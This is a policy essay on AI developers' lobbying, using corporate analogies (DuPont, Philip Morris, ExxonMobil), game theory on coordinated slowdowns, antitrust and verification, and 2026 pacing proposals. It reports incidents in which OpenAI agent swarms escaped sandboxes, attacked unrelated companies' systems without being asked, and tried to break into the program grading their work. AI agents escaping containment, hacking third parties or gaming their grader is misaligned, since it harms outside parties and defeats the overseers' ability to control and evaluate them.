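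Philip Morris had started preparing before it changed its public position. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes an internal presentation from 1999, during the court case, that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unanswered scientific questions. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, trace the plan to Project Sunrise, an eleven-year effort begun in 1996 to make Philip Morris look like a responsible company. The company was partly open about this aim. Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* quotes a lawyer for Altria, its parent company, who hoped that supporting the bill would "solidify" its reputation as the most responsible manufacturer.

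Competitors saw another motive, which was to protect Philip Morris's lead. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Philip Morris had about half the market, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard together had about 38 percent. If companies can hardly advertise, smokers tend to keep buying the brands they know, which helps the leader. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 also didn't need the agency's approval, but new products did unless they closely resembled existing ones. This would be a form of raising rivals' costs, although it would hurt rivals mainly by making it harder to win customers, rather than by making them spend more on compliance.

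Five years after the law passed, Philip Morris still had about half the market, according to Altria's *2014 Annual Report*. Its main brand, Marlboro, fell from 41.8 percent of retail sales in 2009, according to Altria, to 39.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). The competitors had predicted so small a loss, but a strong brand might have done as well without the law. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* attributes much of the change in the market between 2014 and 2019 to the merger of Reynolds and Lorillard, which gave Reynolds the leading menthol brand, Newport. The menthol exemption therefore also protected one of Philip Morris's main competitors, which doesn't fit the idea that the company designed the law only to hurt its rivals.

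The law had mixed results for public health. It gave the agency powers over ingredients and marketing, and let states restrict tobacco advertising again. It also required graphic warnings on cigarette packs, but companies sued, and an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012. The agency issued new warnings in 2020, but *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that companies were still winning delays in December 2022.

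Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market. They worry more about what companies get in exchange for accepting rules. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs but also stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. The warnings were weak, companies used them as a defence when smokers sued, and the ban on state and local advertising rules lasted 44 years.

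### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

ExxonMobil spent years casting doubt on climate science before its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, publicly supported a carbon tax in January 2009. The incoming Obama administration wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Greenpeace's journalism unit, Unearthed, says Tillerson presented the tax as an alternative to that plan. In 2013, after the cap-and-trade bill failed, he said he "would not support putting a carbon tax in place today".

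ExxonMobil later supported the tax again. In 2018 it pledged $1 million over two years to Americans for Carbon Dividends, a group that campaigned for a carbon tax with the revenue returned to the public. That was a very small sum for the company. Keith McCoy, one of its senior Washington lobbyists, estimated in 2021 that one international tax provision in President Biden's infrastructure plan would cost it close to $1 billion.

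McCoy gave this estimate in May 2021 to Unearthed reporters who were posing as recruiters. He told them that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, and that supporting one "gives us a talking point". He agreed when a reporter asked whether the calculation was that the tax would never happen. He also said that he spoke every week to the office of Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote was crucial, and that the company wanted to remove the tax increases and climate measures from Biden's plan.

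ExxonMobil replied that McCoy had not helped develop its policies and that its commitment to carbon pricing was firm. HuffPost reported that the chief executive, Darren Woods, disavowed the remarks. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked Greenpeace for the unedited video so people could judge the comments in context. McCoy may have exaggerated to impress people who seemed to be offering him a job. Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) reports that he also told them ExxonMobil would support a bill if lawmakers put one forward.

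Both of McCoy's claims could be true. ExxonMobil might have accepted an economy-wide tax that it could largely pass on to customers, while feeling sure that it would never have to pay it. Tillerson's retreat in 2013 is better evidence than anything McCoy said, because it was public and came after the threat of cap and trade had gone, which is when a hedging company would retreat under Meckling's model.

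A company can gain from endorsing a regulation without lying. Congress has never passed a carbon tax. Suppose one would cost an oil company $10 billion, and the company's endorsement raises the chance of it passing from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. The endorsement then costs the company $10 million on average. But if it also makes other climate rules that would cost the company $5 billion one percentage point less likely, because the company can say it has a better idea, it saves the company $50 million on average.

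Other oil companies did not all take the same approach. *Enemy of My Enemy* points out that BP, as a member of a business coalition, promoted the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. So a company that wanted a price on carbon could have supported the bill Congress was actually considering.

### Judging the support by what it does to a real bill

DuPont had an interest in the outcome in 1986, but its help was still worth accepting. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances "coalitions of the green and the greedy", and think regulators should look for companies that would gain from a good rule. ExxonMobil's endorsement, however, should not have been counted as a step towards a tax. In these cases, a company's motive matters less than whether it would be better off if the rule passed and whether it is preparing for that. DuPont was paying for research into products it could sell only under a ban, while ExxonMobil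 was lobbying against the climate measures that had some chance of becoming law.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also said they preferred a national policy while supporting a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. This looks uncomfortably like supporting a carbon tax in order to stop cap and trade. But a national AI law is much more likely than a carbon tax ever was. How hard each company works to pass, weaken or defeat the bipartisan FRONTIER Act will be better evidence of whether it wants a national law than a general endorsement.

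Anthropic's leaked draft is closer to Philip Morris's approach, because it includes a power to block models but makes that power hard to use. Philip Morris wanted a regulator with real powers, but not the power to take its main product off the market. The 1965 tobacco law also shows that a concession like the draft's override of state laws can last a long time if the federal rule turns out to be weak. The comparison is limited because Anthropic had helped pass some of those state laws.

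Companies also change their positions when they think regulation is coming anyway. *Breaking Ranks*, a study of business coalitions and climate policy, argues that companies are more likely to oppose a policy together when most would lose from it and it doesn't seem inevitable. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit law, which had almost unanimous backing in the legislature, fits this pattern. Such support can still have value, since DuPont also changed its position when it thought regulation was inevitable.

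### Where AI is different

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence against them was good enough, and it kept that promise 13 years later, when it expected to sell a more profitable replacement. An AI developer told not to release a more capable model has no such replacement. It can keep selling its older models, and a rule that required safety testing might help developers that already test well, but a limit on capability prevents them from selling what customers pay most for. AI developers that make promises like DuPont's will probably lose money by keeping them.

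AI also changes much faster than refrigerants or cigarettes. Twelve years passed between the first warning about CFCs and DuPont's change of position, and eight between Philip Morris's paper and the tobacco law. In about five months, Anthropic went from asking mainly for transparency to asking that the government have the power to block models. A slow legislature could pass a rule for dangers that have already changed. But the same speed should make exemptions for existing products worth less to AI companies. Marlboro is still the leading American cigarette brand, so a rule that exempted existing cigarettes was valuable for decades, but few customers will want today's AI models in 2030.

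AI developers differ most from these companies in what they say about the danger. DuPont denied any immediate hazard even while asking for limits, Philip Morris presented smoking as an informed choice by adults, and ExxonMobil fought climate science before it supported a tax. In each case the company was responding to pressure from scientists, campaigners or courts. Leaders of AI developers have warned of catastrophe themselves, often before governments were paying much attention. Their warnings have added to the pressure for rules that could hurt their own companies, which Meckling's model doesn't predict for a company that expects to lose from regulation.

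Such warnings can still be useful to a company, since they make its products sound powerful and attract staff who care about safety. They also carry little risk while no strict law is likely to pass, as was true of ExxonMobil's endorsement. But they make it harder for the company to justify delay later. DuPont spent a decade saying that the science was unsettled. A developer that has already told the public its technology might be catastrophic can't easily ask lawmakers to wait for proof.

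## What each motive implies for a coordinated slowdown or pause

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if they all cooperated. The comparison fits a developer that wants profit fairly well. But a developer that fears an AI disaster may be in a different game, and would need different conditions before it slowed down.

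### Two games between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to a developer in the two games. The numbers are invented, and their order matters most.

| What the two developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
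| Both race | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival slows down gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. A developer whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

A penalty of 3 for racing changes this. Racing is now worth 1 if the rival slows down and −1 if the rival races, while slowing down is still worth 3 or 0, so slowing down is better in either case. Both developers slow down and get 3 each, and neither incurs the penalty. Even selfish developers should want such a penalty, as long as it applies to both of them.

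Players in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate without a penalty if they play many times, because each can threaten to race in every later round if the other cheats. With these numbers, the threat works if each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. But a developer that gets far enough ahead in one round may not care about the next. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

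In the assurance game, the best outcome for each developer is for both to slow down, and it would race only for fear that its rival will. Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing is better when

4p > p + 2, so p > 2/3.

A developer that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to slow down should race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and slowing down has one of 2.4. At 70 percent, it should slow down. Two developers that both want a slowdown can end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

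The developer needs less confidence that its rival will slow down if slowing alone would hurt it less. Slowing alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, for example, if the developer would quickly find out that its rival was still racing and start racing again. The developer should then slow down if its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so too.

### What each kind of developer would need

| Main motive | What would get it to slow down | Main danger for a deal |
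|---|---|---|
| Profit | A penalty that makes racing unprofitable | It cheats when it expects to get away with it |
| Belief that AI is dangerous | Good evidence that rivals are slowing too | It races because it doesn't trust them |
| Belief that delay is harmful | Only a law it would oppose | It works to defeat or repeal the law |
| Keeping up with rivals | Limits that bind everyone equally | It leaves once a rival gains ground |
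| Signalling | An audience that checks | It agrees to the visible parts and avoids the expensive ones |

A developer that wants profit normally faces the prisoner's dilemma, because it could take customers from a rival that had slowed down. It may still find a joint slowdown attractive, since both developers could spend less on training while customers had no better product to switch to. The leading company has more reason to want one. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. A slowdown that freezes the ranking gives the second-place company much less. If that company gets no more from both slowing than from both racing, a penalty can make it comply, but it has no reason to help create the penalty.

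A purely selfish leader could therefore ask for enforcement too, so asking for it doesn't prove sincerity. When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

A developer that sincerely fears AI could be in the assurance game, because winning the race is worth little to it if the result is a disaster. Anthropic described almost exactly this position in its June essay, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But the systems needed to verify this don't exist yet, so Anthropic doesn't have to act on the promise for now, and a company in the prisoner's dilemma could have made it too. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Outlook Business that Anthropic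 wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take" ahead of its share offering.

A developer may also prefer one kind of deal to another. In November Amodei called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slower pace. In its June essay, Anthropic treated a temporary pause as a real option. These positions are compatible if Amodei thinks other countries would never verifiably stop, but they suggest that Anthropic is much closer to the assurance game for a slowdown than for a pause.

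Sincere belief can also rule out a deal. Someone who thinks delay will cause deaths or let China become dominant would rather both sides race than both slow down. Better evidence about rivals won't change that person's mind.

A developer that spends because its rivals do should welcome mutual restraint in politics as well as in building models. In the lobbying contest described earlier, both sides do better if neither spends, yet each gains by spending in secret. Under a truce, rivals could check fairly easily whether a developer was still funding super PACs, but it would be much harder to check whether it was funding 501(c)(4) groups with anonymous donors. A developer that offered to stop funding political groups if its rivals did too would give good evidence that rivalry was its main motive.

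The developers can cooperate when it suits all of them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to catch Chinese competitors that copy their models by training on the models' answers. Each company gives up little by sharing this information and doesn't have to hold back a product, so this cooperation is weak evidence that they would trust each other in a slowdown.

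A developer that mainly wants to look responsible will agree to whatever is visible and demands little of it. It may sign a voluntary accord and then keep racing, since it gets most of the credit for signing. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that after AI leaders signed a "constitution" in the autumn to police themselves, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". But concern for reputation can also make a deal work. If staff and customers would abandon a developer caught racing, and the developer values that loss at 3, the loss deters racing as a fine of the same size would. This requires that someone outside the company can detect the racing.

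### Racing on is weak evidence, and fighting the rules is stronger

A developer that sincerely fears AI will still race if it expects its rivals to, because slowing alone is the worst outcome in both games. Critics often ask why such developers don't just stop. David Sacks complained in June that Anthropic warned of disaster and then would "race ahead anyway". In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) says in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

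One company slowing down alone could make things worse. An older Astral Codex Ten post argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt most the ones that respond to shame, and put companies that cared less about safety in the lead.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, thinks the leader could act alone. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he suggested that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access. By definition, he argued, the frontier would then not advance. But competitors could use the model to catch up, and one of them would eventually pass the leader. The frontier would stay still only if that company accepted the same restriction, so the proposal needs an agreement after all. (Howard himself would rather spread the technology widely than slow it down.)

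A developer loses less by taking small steps alone than it would in the games. OpenAI paused some of its model development in July, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. A developer with a comfortable lead could also slow down somewhat and still be ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei's strategy of leading by example works to some extent even for a company that isn't in first place, as Amodei accepts. So a developer can refuse to stop completely without weakening its claim to be worried, but not if it never gives up any of its lead.

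Spending against enforceable rules is different, because a developer can stop it without having to trust anyone. In both games a developer prefers both slowing to both racing, and a binding rule is the most dependable way to get both to slow. A company that pays to defeat such a rule is paying to keep both racing, the outcome worth 2. It may have a good reason, but the obvious explanation is that it expects to win the race or doesn't want a slowdown.

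Suppose an observer thinks a developer is as likely to want a coordinated slowdown as not. Suppose also that a developer that wants one would still race without it 95 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would race 99 percent of the time. Seeing the developer race then lowers the chance that it wants a slowdown only from 50 to 49 percent. But if a developer that wants a slowdown would fight a given enforceable rule 20 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would fight it 80 percent of the time, seeing the developer fight the rule lowers that chance from 50 to 20 percent. These percentages are guesses, but any reasonable ones would make lobbying a much better guide than racing to what the developer wants.

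This counts against OpenAI's leaders to some extent. In July Sam Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". But the company had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and its president had given $25 million to Leading the Future. The RAISE Act, which that group attacked in its campaign against Alex Bores, wouldn't have slowed anyone down, but disclosures like those it required would help developers check on each other. In OpenAI's favor, it supported the Illinois law requiring outside audits.

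Anthropic's record is also mixed. Its leaked draft would have overridden three state laws and made it hard to block a model. But in November, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

### Bad rules, and other people's money

A developer can oppose a rule in good faith. Suppose the penalty of 3 applied to only one of the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma. That developer would slow down and get 0, while its rival would race and get 4. Even a company that badly wanted a joint slowdown would be right to fight this rule. It could also object to a rule that measured the wrong thing, or one that an administration could use to punish companies it disliked.

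The best way to judge such an objection is to look at what the developer supports instead. A developer that wants a slowdown should propose changes that keep the penalty and apply it more evenly. If it objects to each bill for a different reason and never supports a similarly strong replacement, its good faith becomes harder to believe. A general statement in favour of federal rules isn't enough to show good faith, since ExxonMobil also had an alternative it preferred to every bill with a chance of passing.

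Much of Leading the Future's money comes from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman personally, not from a developer. This is a strong objection to judging OpenAI's sincerity by the group's spending.

The prospects for a slowdown improve little if the political spending comes from a developer's investors rather than from the developer itself. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of attack ads, the bill's penalty disappears no matter which of them paid for the ads. A developer that disagrees with its investors can say so and lobby openly for the bills they are fighting. If it stays silent, it benefits from their spending without having to defend it.

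### Verification

Even if every developer wanted to slow down, each would need to know whether the others were doing so. Anthropic's June essay compares this problem to arms control, but says training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos because the chips and data centres they use also have many ordinary purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for their medium-range missiles, but countries took decades to develop the methods and trust that such treaties need. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, also calls Anthropic's proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

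In the prisoner's dilemma, weak verification reduces the expected penalty for racing. If the penalty is 3 but inspectors catch only half of those who race, the expected penalty is 1.5. Racing is then worth 2.5 if the rival slows and 0.5 if the rival races, while slowing is worth 3 and 0. This is an assurance game, in which a developer should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If inspectors catch fewer than a third of those who race, the expected penalty is below 1 and racing is better whatever the rival does. Slowing is better whatever the rival does only if inspectors catch more than two thirds.

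A slowdown may be harder to check than a pause. During a pause, an inspector only has to find a large training run to show a violation. During a slowdown, developers are still allowed to train models, so the inspector has to judge whether the models are improving too fast. Some of the improvement comes from better methods, which leave less physical evidence than a new data centre. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes evaluators with employee-like access, partly to solve this problem.

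The deal also has to specify when it starts, when it ends and who decides. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the industry. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) also wanted predictability, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and complained that companies still hadn't used their extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal regardless of the justification. A coordinated pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

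Developers couldn't count on safety as a defence even if a court weighed the benefits. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government chose not to sue.

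The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is higher if each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and highest if developers sign a formal contract with one another. The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, are also the best proof that competitors made an illegal agreement, so the legally safest version leaves developers in the prisoner's dilemma.

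Paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini are already represented in a lawsuit, filed on 18 September, over an alleged agreement to slow down (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that the companies made this agreement when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay six days earlier, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The suit may well fail, because publicly endorsing an essay is much less than a contract to limit output. But it still gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against anything more definite.

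Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Officials linked the request for an antitrust exemption to the companies' political activity. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The suspicion has some basis, because companies that wanted to spend less on competing with each other would ask for the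 same thing. When a developer lobbies for strict rules, it can therefore make officials less willing to allow the agreement it says it wants.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies could help. One wanted the Justice Department and the FTC to promptly answer companies' questions about particular plans, but warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The two agencies are already updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Guidance might be enough for developers in the assurance game, who mainly need to talk and check on each other, but it wouldn't create a penalty for defecting for those in the prisoner's dilemma.

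Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop when a model reached specified levels of ability, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. He also considers this the least likely solution in the near term. If the private agreements strong enough to restrain profit-seekers are also the most likely to be illegal, an enforceable slowdown will probably have to come from legislators. Political spending against strict AI laws would then be a direct obstacle to a slowdown, whatever the donors' motives.

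### Developers outside the deal, and China

The games have only two players, and each additional developer makes trust harder. Suppose a developer in the assurance game has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to slow down, and the deal fails if any one of them races. The chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is just too low for the developer to join. With only two such rivals, the chance is 81 percent, which is high enough that it should join.

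Developers that never join the slowdown can also catch up. If they are six months behind and keep improving at full speed while the members halve their pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after a year. If the members stopped completely, it would close in six months. Outsiders that learn by copying the leading models would probably take longer, because they would have less to copy. But anyone can download an open-weight model and keep developing it, so a deal among a few large companies can't control what happens to models already released.

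The Trump administration's main objection to a pause is that China would not join it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If officials believe this, they will not impose the penalties American developers would need to hold one another to a slowdown, even if all those developers want them. A joint slowdown would also require China to accept inspections, or the United States to have some other way to tell whether Chinese developers had slowed down.

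Anthropic accepts part of the objection. It says democracies must lead in AI, which limits how much of a slowdown it would accept if China didn't join. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can also slow China, chiefly with export controls. The controls would give American developers more time, but they may make a deal with China harder to reach, because a country, like a company, has reason to refuse an agreement that it expects to keep it in second place.

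Developers with almost any motive can argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. A developer seeking profit can use this as a patriotic reason to keep racing, and one that sincerely wants to slow down can also worry about it. A developer that believes the argument should be able to say how large a lead over China would be enough to allow a slowdown, and should support binding limits at home for as long as that lead lasts.

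## What developers proposed and did about a slowdown in late 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". In September he called for a slowdown. By the end of November, OpenAI had proposed limits on how capable AI may become, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

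### The January argument

Amodei thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because AI was worth so much to them and nobody could enforce a deal.

He did allow for "a slight moderation", in which democracies could deny their rivals chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Industry standards and regulation would manage the race between their own companies. He was pessimistic about even this, because American policymakers had rejected most of it and the companies stood to make trillions of dollars a year.

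In the essay, Amodei also worried that the wealth of technology companies was becoming tied to the interests of the government, and wrote that companies should choose not to be part of it. He described Anthropic as "a policy actor and not a political one". Yet within weeks the company gave its first $20 million to Public First Action, a group that takes part in elections, though Anthropic's gift could not be used for them.

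Amodei added that people had warned him that speaking up for regulation would bring unfavourable treatment. He wrote that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. By his account, then, advocacy had not yet harmed Anthropic much in ways investors cared about, though the dispute with the Pentagon later changed that.

### What changed his mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September, gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei also feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

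The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the program that was grading its work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI, because milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

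He also thought that extra time had become more useful. When campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn a great deal about what goes wrong from the models of 2026. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

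These are all reasons to want a slowdown more, but none of them resolves the January objection that China would carry on. The September plan deals with China much as the "slight moderation" did, by slowing only as far as the American lead allows, so Amodei's view changed less than the two headlines suggest. In January he ruled out stopping and substantially slowing, but in his second essay, on 30 November, he ruled out only stopping and pausing.

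Amodei's essays don't show whether anything else influenced him. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for help in "pacing the frontier" in July, and he adopted their phrase. By September Anthropic was also in the lead, so a slowdown would hurt it less. He gives neither as a reason, and his stated reasons are enough to explain the change.

### Three steps, only one of them a commitment

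Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He did not mean that companies should stop training. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

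Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step doesn't slow anything down by itself, but the other two would depend on it, since developers need some way to check on each other. A company also gives up relatively little by taking it. The evaluators may learn secrets or embarrass the company, but it can keep training and selling models.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research, and that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. This is weak evidence against Karpf's fear that embedded evaluators would become too lenient, though one report after a few weeks doesn't show how they would behave over several years. Anthropic also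 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. If every company does this, evaluators' findings will reassure its competitors only if they trust the evaluators' judgement.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified level of capability. An inspector could in principle check whether developers complied with that, whereas the company and its evaluators decide what counts as "adequate time". The group had earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now thinks starting domestically may be good.

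The September essay quickly drew support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the leaders of some of the largest AI companies as joining the call. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but doubted that it was a turning point, because other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up. Endorsing the essay did not commit a company to any limit, but it did lead to the antitrust lawsuit that customers filed six days later.

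### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, the accord called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, so a signatory that races ahead faces no legal penalty.

An agreement without penalties can still help developers that would slow down if they trusted each other, because each signature gives a little evidence of what a rival intends. But a company had good reasons to sign a White House document whatever it thought about slowing down, since the government had taken Anthropic's models offline in June and could act against the others too. Rivals therefore learn little from a signature, and the accord does nothing to restrain a developer that wants to race.

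President Trump also rejected working with China on AI safety, so Amodei's third step lacks the government support it depends on. In September, during a Chinese state visit, his administration agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay. A hotline lets one country warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what either may build. Without such a limit, American developers can slow down only as much as they are willing to let their lead shrink.

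### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman signed it jointly with the company. They still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they credit commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

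*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains Altman and Brockman's proposal for successive limits on AI's intelligence. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

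The post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. As it stands, the proposal doesn't constrain OpenAI, but a numerical limit could put the company at a serious disadvantage. For example, if a developer reached the limit and needed nine months to learn how to monitor the next generation of models, it would have to hold back for that time while less advanced competitors caught up.

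In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Because it followed an incident, the pause is better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to a scare than of whether it would honour a limit when everything seemed to be going well.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a 10 percent chance on average has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a 20 percent chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. (The average is geometric, and the more common figure, loss, is the logarithm of perplexity.) OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

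Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea a week earlier and published the company's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI therefore gave up some information to its competitors, but it didn't give up any progress.

Under Pachocki's scheme, each developer would individually adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Antitrust lawyers would probably prefer this to a contract between competitors. But each company would judge its own progress, at the time when it had the strongest incentive to conclude that it had reached the milestone.

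### Anthropic's answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but doubted that loss would work as a limit.

A developer trains a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in reinforcement learning it then learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Loss measures only the first stage, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep making the model more capable in the second stage.

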